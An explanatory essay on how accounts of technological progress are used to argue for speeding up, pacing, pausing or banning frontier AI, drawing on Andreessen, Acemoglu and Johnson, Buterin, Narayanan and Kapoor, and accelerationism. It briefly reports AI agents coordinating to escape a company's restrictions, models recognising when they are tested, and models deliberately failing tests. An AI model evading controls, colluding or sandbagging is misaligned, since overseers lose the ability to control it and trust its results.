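# How accounts of technological progress are used to argue for speeding up or slowing down frontier AI

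## What a progress narrative is and how it becomes an argument about speed

A progress narrative is an account of how technology or history has advanced, offered as a reason for a policy. In the dispute over artificial intelligence, the policy is usually about whether companies and governments should build more capable systems faster, more slowly or not at all. Some of these accounts use examples such as the steam engine and vaccines to support the general claim that invention makes people richer and healthier. Others focus on inventions that did serious damage before anyone learned to manage them.

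A progress narrative does not settle how fast AI should be developed. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called AI and robotics "the most sweeping technological revolution in the history of humanity" and proposed a pause in AI development. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents the pause as a response to the scale and speed of the change. In September President Donald Trump told the United Nations that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that the United States would encourage it and not rein it in, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The two men hardly differ on the size of the change, and they disagree about how to respond because of other beliefs they hold.

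### The terms of the dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A slowdown at the frontier would therefore leave existing products available. Rodriguez (2026) points out in an explainer for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people would go on using ChatGPT or Claude exactly as before. The systems that count as frontier AI also change over time. Two years ago the public knew AI mainly for looking things up and making images, whereas AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes current frontier models that solve long problems independently and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

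Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. In one failure of alignment, at OpenAI in July 2026, more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

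Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Public statements often leave it unclear whether the speaker means an outcome this severe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, which might or might not mean an existential catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who used the term explicitly and called such a catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path.

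Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Common Dreams reserves the term for models that build better versions of themselves without human input, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, apply it to AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for each day that its human researchers do, so under a loose definition the process has started. This matters to any argument about speed because the amount of progress made in a month would no longer be fixed. A company that paused for a month today would fall about a month behind, but it could fall several months behind if its rival had automated all of its research.

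### Five premises between the narrative and the policy

Arguing from a history of technology to a recommended speed requires at least five additional claims, and most public arguments leave some of them unstated.

The argument first needs a forecast for AI, because the historical record covers other inventions. A person can accept a hopeful history and still deny that AI continues it, for example by arguing that AI, unlike a steam engine, could act independently of human control. The forecast must also cover timing, because benefits that are fifty years away whatever anyone does give little reason to hurry now.

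An argument for speeding up or slowing down AI depends on the claim that somebody can change the pace. If nothing anyone does affects when powerful AI arrives, calls to slow down and calls to speed up are equally pointless. People who say that progress is unstoppable but also ask governments to clear obstacles out of its way need a narrower claim, that progress can be sped up but not held back.

The argument has to estimate what people would lose from a year's delay, and who would lose it. That depends on what the delay withholds. Rodriguez argues that today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy, so a halt to new ones would leave most of the near-term benefit in reach. An accelerationist can reply that only the next systems will find the cures worth hurrying for. If that is right, the loss from delay is much greater, but the history of earlier inventions doesn't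 show whether it is right.

A model of risk describes how danger varies with speed. Danger may fall as researchers get more time to prepare, or it may stay the same however long they wait. It may even grow if waiting leaves people exposed to diseases or wars that better AI would have prevented. Each possibility supports a different speed, so the claim that AI is dangerous is not enough to determine how fast to develop it.

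The last addition is a baseline, meaning what the speaker assumes will happen if nobody follows the recommended policy. Two people can agree on everything else and still disagree about an American pause because they compare it with different alternatives. A pause looks safe compared with a world in which American companies race on and lose control of their systems, but reckless compared with one in which China carries on alone and wins.

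### One narrative, two conclusions

The same hopeful narrative, that technology has made people much better off and AI will continue this, can support arguments for either speed or caution. Someone who fully accepts it can argue for hurrying because delay withholds the benefits, or for going carefully because failure would forfeit all of them.

| What each adds | Hurry | Go carefully |
| --- | --- | --- |
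| Forecast | AI will bring great benefits, and people can repair mistakes along the way | AI will bring great benefits if it works, and some mistakes would leave nobody able to repair them |
| Pace | Policy can bring the date forward | Policy can push the date back |
| Value of time | Every year without the benefit means avoidable illness and poverty | A year's wait is small beside everything that comes after it |
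| Risk | Waiting does not make failure less likely | Preparation makes failure less likely |
| Baseline | Without a push, rules and timidity will hold AI back | Without restraint, developers will outrun the work on safety |

The sentence becomes an argument for speed if we add that the benefit is secure, or at least that waiting would not make it more secure. To argue for care instead, a writer adds that people could lose the benefit permanently and that taking more time makes this less likely.

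A toy calculation shows how the two trade off. Let V be the value of AI that works, if developers build it now, and count failure as worth nothing. Let p be the chance of failure if they build now, r the amount by which a year of preparation lowers that chance, and c the share of V that a year's delay loses. Building now is worth (1 − p)V on average. Building a year later is worth (1 − p + r)(1 − c)V. Waiting is better when

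r > c(1 − p)/(1 − c).

Suppose the chance of failure now is 10% and a year's delay loses 2% of the value. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by more than about 1.8 percentage points. If the chance falls to 7%, the expected value of waiting is 0.93 × 0.98 ≈ 0.911, compared with 0.900 for building now. If it falls only to 9%, the expected value is 0.91 × 0.98 ≈ 0.892, so building now is better. If nobody learns anything during the year, r is zero and any delay is a loss. If a less careful rival uses the year to build first, r is negative and the case for hurrying is stronger.

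V cancels out of the condition. A progress narrative is mostly a claim about V, the amount of good AI will do, and in this simple set-up a larger V raises the value of hurrying and the value of care in the same proportion. A more enthusiastic account of progress therefore cannot by itself justify speed. The set-up is incomplete. Extinction would also destroy what people already have, which lowers the reduction in risk needed to justify waiting. The size of c also depends heavily on whose benefits count, because a year is a sizeable share of the time left to someone now alive but a tiny share of a future lasting millions of years.

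### Acceleration, pacing, a pause and a ban

Acceleration is a policy of making frontier AI advance faster or removing what slows it. Pacing limits how fast frontier capabilities advance without halting development. Rodriguez describes two ways to pace development: safety checkpoints and speed limits. Under safety checkpoints, a company may continue until a model reaches some dangerous level of capability, and must then prove that it can control the model before making it more powerful. A speed limit applies before any danger appears. It could be a slowly rising cap on the computing power a company may use to train one model. Checkpoints cause little delay when a model is safe, but they depend on tests that can detect whether it is, and testers found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could recognise about half the time that it was being tested. A limit on computing power needs no such test, but engineers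 keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of chips.

A pause halts the training of more capable systems for a set time or until a condition is met. Its effect depends on who pauses. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks while smaller research inside the company continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). This pauses one model's training and, at most, slows the frontier as a whole.

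A ban forbids a class of systems outright. Most bans target superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is a theoretical AI that surpasses artificial general intelligence, itself a theoretical AI equal to human reasoning.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled on 23 September 2026, would pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get the department's approval before public release. The bill would also permanently ban any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or has the means to destroy or disempower humanity. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and the bill would direct the government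 to seek international agreements to the same end.

The bill's reach depends on its exact wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, drew the line at systems that "match or exceed" human performance, which would have included artificial general intelligence too. The September wording dropped "match". But Roll Call reports that the bill would also forbid "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Researchers have already caught models failing tests on purpose to avoid the consequences of doing well. Depending on how the new department read it, the precursor clause could therefore affect systems much closer to today's than superintelligence is, although Casar says the bill would not pause all AI.

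The choice between pacing and stopping follows from different models of risk, which are reflected in the metaphors people use. Amodei, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", writes of a treacherous stretch of a journey that calls for slower driving. Sanders describes a car racing towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake. Common Dreams sets the two metaphors side by side. Slower driving can get a car safely through a treacherous stretch, but would still take it over a cliff.

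### From the pause letter to December 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. Accelerationist manifestos followed later that year, the best known being the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. In October 2025 the institute organised a second appeal, which asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. This appeal set no time limit and applied only to superintelligence, rather than to every system beyond the current frontier.

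The dispute entered American party politics in September 2026, after the summer's incidents at OpenAI and other companies. On 3 September Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to pace frontier AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, backed a slowdown. Two days later, Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) reported the president's reply that whoever wins with AI wins.

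The administration has held to that position since. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, summarises it as a belief that the United States is in a contest with China for AI leadership and stays ahead by regulating as little as possible, along with a suspicion that the warnings are overblown or self-serving. Trump does accept that there is some risk. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" with some bad elements that need careful management, but opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Days earlier, his Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. A government that tries to slow a rival's AI accepts that policy can change the pace.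 So the refusal to slow down at home rests on the baseline (China wins if America waits) and a mild view of the risk, not on a belief that progress is unstoppable.

Trump promises to encourage superintelligence and Sanders promises to ban it, but they disagree less directly than it sounds because they use the word differently. Trump means AI in general, and has told his administration to write "super intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence". Sanders means a kind of AI that nobody has yet built.

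The White House has preferred voluntary measures. At the end of September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, this time proposing legislation. Within hours Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, which would restrict AI's capabilities but not the pace of its development.

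As of early December 2026, no federal law slows frontier AI. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A new group, Irreplaceable, has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. AP reports that they have not agreed on a bill, though several are circulating and some Republicans have joined proposals to slow development. The Sanders and Casar bill lapses with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so a law that slows frontier AI in the next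 two years will need Trump's consent or the votes of many Republicans.

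## Past technology as evidence about AI

Most arguments for building AI quickly start from the record of earlier inventions. As technology improved, people grew richer and lived longer, and many of the disasters that critics predicted never happened. Few writers on either side deny this, but the two sides disagree about why things went well and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

### The inductive argument

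Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, gave the best-known version of the argument from history. The manifesto is a string of short declarations, but one can arrange them into four steps:

1. Technology has made people better off. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are finite, so technology is the only source of growth that can last. It lowers prices and raises wages, and by 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before.
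2. The people who feared it were mostly wrong. Luddites and communists complained for hundreds of years while living standards kept rising.
3. AI is another such technology. It will make workers more productive, as earlier machines did, and it will help to cure diseases, as earlier medicine did.
4. Restraint therefore costs more than it saves. AI could prevent deaths from illness, car crashes and pandemics, so any slowdown "will cost lives".

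Andreessen goes as far as to call the deaths that a slowed-down AI would have prevented a form of murder.

There is good evidence that technology has made people better off. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which gains from better food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh the dips from both world wars and the Spanish flu. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote the essay as a partly sympathetic reply to Andreessen. He also supports the optimists with an example of harm caused by mistaken fear. The "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s, which held that population and industry would exhaust the Earth's resources, ended up inspiring China's one-child policy and mass forced sterilisations in India.

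Andreessen puts worry about AI in the same category. Fortune (2023) reported that a few months before the manifesto, he called it the freakout of the present era and compared it to "COVID hysteria".

The argument that AI will probably be safe because past inventions were is an appeal to a base rate. If n inventions in a row have been safe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next one is unsafe. After a hundred major inventions without an extinction, that is 1/102, or about 1%. Anyone who gives AI a much higher chance of ending in catastrophe therefore needs specific evidence about AI. But a hundred safe inventions cannot bring the estimate much below 1%, and a 1% chance of extinction is still a serious reason for care. The formula also assumes that AI has the same underlying risk as earlier inventions, which is the point in dispute.

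### Who received the gains

Andreessen says that markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity, so technology raises wages by raising productivity. He thinks 300 years of history prove it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reject this in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They accept that industrial technology eventually made ordinary people much richer, but argue that the gains spread only when workers and institutions were strong enough to make owners share them.

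Their economic argument is that new machines can raise average productivity (output per worker) without raising marginal productivity (the output one more worker would add). Suppose ten people in a workshop make 100 chairs a day, and an eleventh would add about ten. The owner then buys machines with which five people can make 150 chairs a day. Output per worker triples from 10 to 30, but a sixth worker might add only one chair. The owner has little reason to hire more people or to raise wages to keep the current workers. Other machines create new tasks for people, which raises the demand for workers.

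Acemoglu and Johnson write that for decades after Britain's first cotton mills opened, output grew while most workers' wages hardly rose and their hours got longer. In their account, wages picked up from about the middle of the nineteenth century, when workers had gained some political power and new industries such as the railways needed more of them.

An optimist can answer that the mill workers' descendants still ended up far richer, and that slower industrialisation would have delayed this. Andreessen adds that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, a figure he takes from the economist William Nordhaus, so the other 98% goes to society. That figure measures how inventors and everyone else split the gains, not when a particular worker will receive a share, and it leaves out damage to people who neither sell nor buy the product. Andreessen also relies on comparative advantage,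 the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, and concludes that free markets guarantee high employment whatever machines can do. The principle does imply that people will have something to trade with more capable machines, but what they earn from it could be too little to live on.

*Power and Progress* mainly argues for steering technology. It recommends stronger bargaining power for workers and more research into tools that make people more useful, and Buterin reads it as hinting at AI that works alongside people. The history it describes supports going slower only if AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt.

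### How fast inventions spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also compare AI with earlier inventions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Unlike Andreessen, they take the comparison as a reason to expect AI to spread slowly. Electricity and the internet took decades to change the economy because companies had to reorganise their work before they benefited much. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a 2025 summary of the paper and of a debate about it, lists regulatory, practical and economic obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to make AI take about as long.

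Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a model's capability from its power. A more capable model does not automatically have more influence over the world, because people decide where to use it, what it may do and who checks its work. They don't rule out eventual superintelligence, but they reject the idea that it will arrive suddenly in the next few years, so they see no need for drastic limits on development. They want governments to reduce their uncertainty about AI and build resilience, meaning the ability of hospitals, banks, power grids and other institutions to withstand failures and attacks. They think restricting development to a few licensed companies would make society more fragile, because a failure at one company could then affect everybody.

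In May 2025 Kapoor debated Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about two years. Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slower path was plausible but thought it less likely. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China create special economic zones without the usual obstacles, because neither wants to lose the race. Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in monitoring AI systems, while Lifland expected other AI systems to take over that role after a short transition. They agreed that governments should require more openness about what models can do and prepare for shocks to employment.

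Some of this disagreement can be tested soon. *AI 2027* forecast that by March 2027 the best model would write code better than any human and 30 times as fast. If that does not happen by then, the case for gradual change gets stronger, but a delay of only a year or two would still count against a forecast of change over decades.

The slow spread of AI gives less protection against accidents during development. The OpenAI agents that got round their restrictions in July 2026 were running inside the company that built them, so it made no difference how many hospitals or factories had adopted AI by then. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better security inside the company would have prevented this, and that ordinary rules can require it. But such rules would cover how companies develop AI as well as how their customers use it.

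### Were the fears wrong, or did people act on them?

The manifesto lists problems that technology solved, including heat, which people solved with air conditioning. Early air conditioners and refrigerators used chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Chemists warned of this in 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase the chemicals out. The ozone layer is now recovering, so someone looking back could easily count the warning as another false alarm.

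A fear can fail to come true because the danger never existed or because people took it seriously. Only cases where the danger never existed are a reason to ignore the next warning. Buterin thinks many environmental successes happened because people took the danger seriously. He writes that one version of a technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes, but that this takes deliberate effort. In 2014, air pollution in Chinese cities was bad enough to shorten lives by an estimated five years or more, but by 2020 the air often seemed to him as clean as in many Western cities. He credits governments and public pressure for changes like this. He also argues that solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about climate change led engineers to work on them and governments to fund the research.

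Andreessen credits technology and wealth for environmental improvements. He notes that carbon emissions per person in the United States are lower than a century ago, and that the centrally planned Soviet Union treated its environment much worse. He is partly right. Governments could phase out chlorofluorocarbons at a tolerable cost because chemists could make substitutes. But manufacturers had no strong reason to switch until a treaty made them, so it is hard to give all the credit to either the technology or the treaty.

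Nuclear power is Andreessen's main example of restraint doing damage. In 1973 President Nixon proposed building 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the country never did. Andreessen blames the Precautionary Principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have good reason to think it is safe, and calls the result perhaps the worst mistake of Western society in his lifetime. If those plants would have replaced coal, they would have made the air much cleaner, among other benefits. The example shows that caution can do great harm, but not how often caution is a mistake. Existing reactors have a good safety record, but they are heavily regulated, so that record is weak evidence of how safe 1,000 lightly regulated ones would have been.

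The ozone treaty is a weak precedent for pausing AI. Governments acted after scientists had identified a specific harm and expected a replacement for the chemicals causing it, and manufacturers could keep making refrigerators. The treaty better supports narrow rules adopted in response to evidence. Whether such rules are enough for AI depends on whether the evidence would arrive in time to prevent harm.

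### Which inventions AI resembles

Buterin agrees with Andreessen that pessimists were wrong on balance about most of the inventions usually compared with AI, such as the printing press, the telephone, the aeroplane and contraception. But he thinks AI is a new type of mind that may overtake humans, and so belongs on a shorter list with the origin of life, many-celled organisms overtaking single cells, humans overtaking monkeys and, perhaps, the Industrial Revolution. Such changes can go badly for those overtaken, as the arrival of humans did for monkeys.

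Optimists can object that he chose the list to fit his conclusion. Every important invention was unprecedented in some way, and monkeys did not design humans, test them or decide which ones to keep. AI developers do all of that, and Andreessen insists that people will always be the masters of their technology. This is a good objection if developers can make AI systems do what they intend, but the incident in July suggests that they cannot yet do so reliably. The argument is then about how well people can control particular AI systems, and the history of telephones offers little evidence for either side.

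The ability to do research also sets AI apart from earlier tools. A microscope helped biologists see more, but a biologist still had to decide what to look at and work out what it meant. OpenAI says its agents already do more of its research work than its people do. If that makes progress faster, society will have less time to correct mistakes. Thirteen years passed between the warning about chlorofluorocarbons and the treaty. If the technology had been improving three times as fast, it would have changed as much in those 13 years as it otherwise would have in 39.

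An optimist would see AI that helps to build better AI as part of an old pattern. People have long used machine tools to make better machine tools, and Andreessen cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that technological advances feed on each other. AI might also help regulators and safety researchers to work faster. AI systems that did research very quickly would still have to wait for experiments, factories and customers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this.

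That last reply weakens the argument for hurrying, though. If experiments and clinical trials are what hold medicine back, then a year's delay in AI delays new cures by much less than a year, and the claim that slowing down will lead to many deaths is much weaker. Andreessen wants to treat AI as similar enough to past technology for history to be a good guide, but also as so powerful that any delay would be a disaster. He could consistently say that AI is exceptionally capable but about as easy to control as earlier technology. However, the historical record is not evidence for this, because no earlier invention had that combination.

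### What survivors cannot observe

Nobody can look back on an invention that killed everyone, so past inventions may have been more dangerous than their record makes them look. Suppose that each of ten powerful inventions carried a 20% chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Anyone alive afterwards would look back on ten inventions and no extinctions, just as they would if the inventions had carried no risk.

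Philosophers disagree about whether survival is then evidence of safety. On one view, people might not have survived, so their survival favours the harmless hypothesis by about nine to one (1 divided by 0.11). On another, survival must be taken as given because people could not have observed anything else, so it favours neither hypothesis. On this second view, the 1% from Laplace's rule is no guide to the danger, since survivors would calculate the same number however dangerous the inventions had been.

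But disasters that fall short of extinction leave survivors who can record them. If powerful inventions had often come close to ending humanity, one would expect a few of them to have killed a third or half of it, and none has. This is a strong reply for dangers that vary in scale, such as war and pollution. It is weaker for AI if Buterin is right that the worst case is different in kind. He thinks that even a nuclear war or an artificial pandemic would leave people somewhere to rebuild, whereas a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave no one. Developers can still learn from smaller AI failures if these come first and somebody notices them, though OpenAI was slow to notice the one in July.

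### Changing the order of inventions

These objections don't settle what to do with a technology that is probably good and possibly disastrous. One answer is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection exists before people need it. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that more technology is usually better, but argues that its direction also matters and that companies maximising profit will not find the right direction by themselves.

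Buterin calls his version d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The name is a variation on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress in general. Buterin thinks that people live more safely and freely where defence is easier than attack, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that technology could make defence easier elsewhere through secure software, clean indoor air or supplies that don't depend on long international routes. Investors have begun to fund defensive technologies. In its interview with Buterin, 80,000 Hours advertised a start-up programme for them that pays founders' living costs for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

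Engineered diseases are one example. Buterin notes that a person can already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and have it delivered within five days. He wants the world to be able to detect a new pandemic and give people everywhere access to a vaccine within a month. Suppose, with invented dates, that an amateur will be able to make a pandemic virus in year 10 and the defences will be ready in year 15.

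| Policy | Attack possible | Defence ready | Years exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change nothing | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 |
| Double the speed of everything | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Bring only the defence forward by 6 years | Year 10 | Year 9 | 0 |
| Delay only the attack by 6 years | Year 16 | Year 15 | 0 |

Speeding up all technology helps by shortening the dangerous period between the harmful invention and the defence against it, but it can't remove that period because the two still arrive in the same order. Working on the defence alone removes it without delaying any of the good uses of genetic engineering, which is why the idea appeals to people who dislike bans.

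The standard objection is that protective and dangerous uses are hard to separate. A system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Buterin admits that some technologies are both protective and dangerous, and that a technology's role may change over time, but replies that a principle can be useful even if its boundaries are unclear. People disagree about what counts as freedom, for example, but still value it. This is a fair answer for air filters, which are hard to use as weapons. It works less well for frontier AI, because a model that can find the flaws in a bank's software is equally useful to the bank and to a thief. For such a model, who gets access first matters more than the order in which technologies are invented. If the bank gets the model six months earlier, it can repair the flaws before the thief looks for them.

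Buterin does not think defensive technology solves the problem of superintelligence. He expects somebody to build superintelligence eventually unless a world government prevents it, and he distrusts such a government. In nine small online polls, he asked people to choose between delaying advanced AI by ten years for everyone and giving one organisation a monopoly with a ten-year head start. A majority chose the delay every time. In the long term, he hopes people will merge with AI, starting with devices that connect brains to computers.

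Concentration of power was also a central topic when Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, who promotes e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. a16z crypto, part of Andreessen's investment firm, published the conversation as *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). The two discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration and whether AI should slow down. According to a short account by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin compared control of frontier AI by a single company or state to a nuclear monopoly, while Verdon argued that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. Verdon also uses thermodynamics to argue for acceleration.

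Verdon's claim is partly historical, and Andreessen makes a similar one when he writes that markets prevent monopolies. Buterin gives a counterexample from his own industry. The program Prysm once ran more than 70% of Ethereum's network, and its share fell below 45% only after people worked deliberately to reduce it. He adds that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies. If self-improving AI gives the leader a growing advantage, competition may not spread power.

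In 2023 Buterin wrote that arguments for slowing down technology made him very uneasy. On 8 November 2026, a few days after voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, he said he favoured building AI data centres more slowly. According to Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he argued that algorithms are improving so quickly that existing data centres will do in four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. He thought the world needs the extra time to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological risks. He also argued that slowing AI by a year would slow research by much less than a year, because so much else holds science back. He said that none of this relied on "doomer arguments". But if existing data centres catch up that quickly, the slowdown gives defenders at most about two more years.

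## Claims that technological progress cannot be stopped

Buterin's proposal to build data centres more slowly is pointless if nobody can slow AI down. Many people, including some who fear AI, believe that nobody can slow it by much. Their view is a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own path and human choices hardly affect it.

### What "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls a technology inevitable may be making any of three claims:

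1. Somebody will invent it eventually.
2. Nobody can change when that happens.
3. Nobody can change what form it takes.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a careful version of the claim that possible technologies will eventually be invented, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases (quoted in Grace, 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI*). The conjecture gives no dates, so it would still be true if a capability took a thousand years to arrive.

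Penicillin shows how much the date a technology arrives can vary. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939, according to Grace. Around 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. With that much demand, somebody was very likely to develop the drug eventually, but it came about a decade later than it might have.

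The form of a technology can change too, as refrigerators did when manufacturers stopped using chlorofluorocarbons. Similarly, someone could be certain that machines will one day be able to do every job and still think that laws will affect who controls the machines and which jobs people keep.

### From Marx to effective accelerationism

The belief that history moves in a particular direction is much older than AI, and people have long used it to argue for faster change. In January 1848 Karl Marx gave a speech in Brussels, *On the Question of Free Trade*, about Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, its taxes on imported grain. The free traders who had campaigned for repeal promised workers cheap food and high wages. Marx replied that cheaper bread would let employers pay less, and that growing industry would replace workers with machines. In Manchester, 36 factories employed 1,088 cotton spinners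 in 1829. By 1841 they employed only 448, who together tended over 53,000 more spindles than the larger workforce had.

Marx nevertheless voted for free trade in the end. He thought that tariffs preserved the existing order, whereas free trade would push the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme and so hasten the revolution. His collaborator Friedrich Engels wrote in 1888 that this was Marx's only reason.

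John Bowring and Karl Marx both wanted free trade, but for opposite purposes. Bowring expected it to make the nation prosperous and described the starvation of the hand-loom weavers as temporary suffering on the way, while Marx expected it to make workers' lives worse until they overthrew the system. In a satirical novel that Steven Shaviro discusses in *No Speed Limit*, his introduction to accelerationism, Marxists follow Marx's reasoning and spread markets so eagerly that nobody can tell them from ruthless capitalists.

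Marx did not think the date of the revolution was fixed, since he would then have had no reason to vote for or against free trade. His argument worked only if the revolution was coming and trade policy could bring it closer. Britain kept broadly free trade until the early 1930s and had no revolution. Shaviro thinks crises have tended to help capitalism renew itself, which is a serious problem for anyone who makes things worse in the hope of a better system afterwards.

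The philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari revived the idea in 1972, when they suggested going further into the market rather than withdrawing from it. The critic Benjamin Noys named it accelerationism in 2010. Nick Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* quotes Marx's speech as a forerunner but drops its goal. Land describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other without limit. In his account, the process has no purpose except its own growth, and it is speeding up so much that institutions no longer have time to decide anything about it. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried in 2013 to build a left-wing version that would keep the technology and discard capitalism. Land dismissed this because he thinks whatever drives acceleration is capital by definition.

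Land gives people little reason to want acceleration. Effective accelerationism tries to supply one from physics. Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argues as follows:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and dissipate more of that energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore favours futures in which matter captures more energy.
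3. Life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly effective ways of doing so.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help the process to accelerate.

The last step does not follow from the others. Nature also favoured high infant mortality, and people were right to resist it. This objection appears in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum post that accepts England's mathematics but denies that it supports steps 2 and 3. England's equation compares how likely a system is to end up in one state or another, and it has four terms:

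- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium with its surroundings
- how easily the process leading to it could run backwards
- how much energy the process dissipates on average
- how much that amount varies between different routes to the same state.

More dissipation favours a state only if the other terms are equal, and working those out for a planet would require knowing its chemistry in detail. A tree makes little difference to dissipation, because sunlight turns into heat whether it falls on leaves or on bare soil. Mercury has no life, but it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy as the Earth. England's result applies to systems that keep receiving usable energy from an outside source. Nobody knows of such a source for the universe as a whole, so the result does not show that the universe favours anything.

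Even a sound thermodynamic argument would be little help in predicting the speed of technological progress. For example, graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, so in principle diamonds turn into graphite, but the change is too slow to notice.

Jezos also argues, without relying on physics, that an economy is too complicated for any central authority to understand. He concludes that many competing experiments will adapt better than a plan, and that heavy regulation slows progress by reducing the variety of experiments. This is a reasonable argument for competition when people can survive the failed experiments and learn from them. But it assumes that regulation can slow progress, which conflicts with the claim that nobody can stop it.

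### Mechanize's case for inevitability

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, use history to argue for technological determinism. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, because each invention depends on earlier ones and economic incentives drive people to develop them. They call this structure the tech tree, a term that Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces to the strategy game Civilization. In the game, the tree fixes each invention's prerequisites, but players choose which branch to research first and how much to spend on it.

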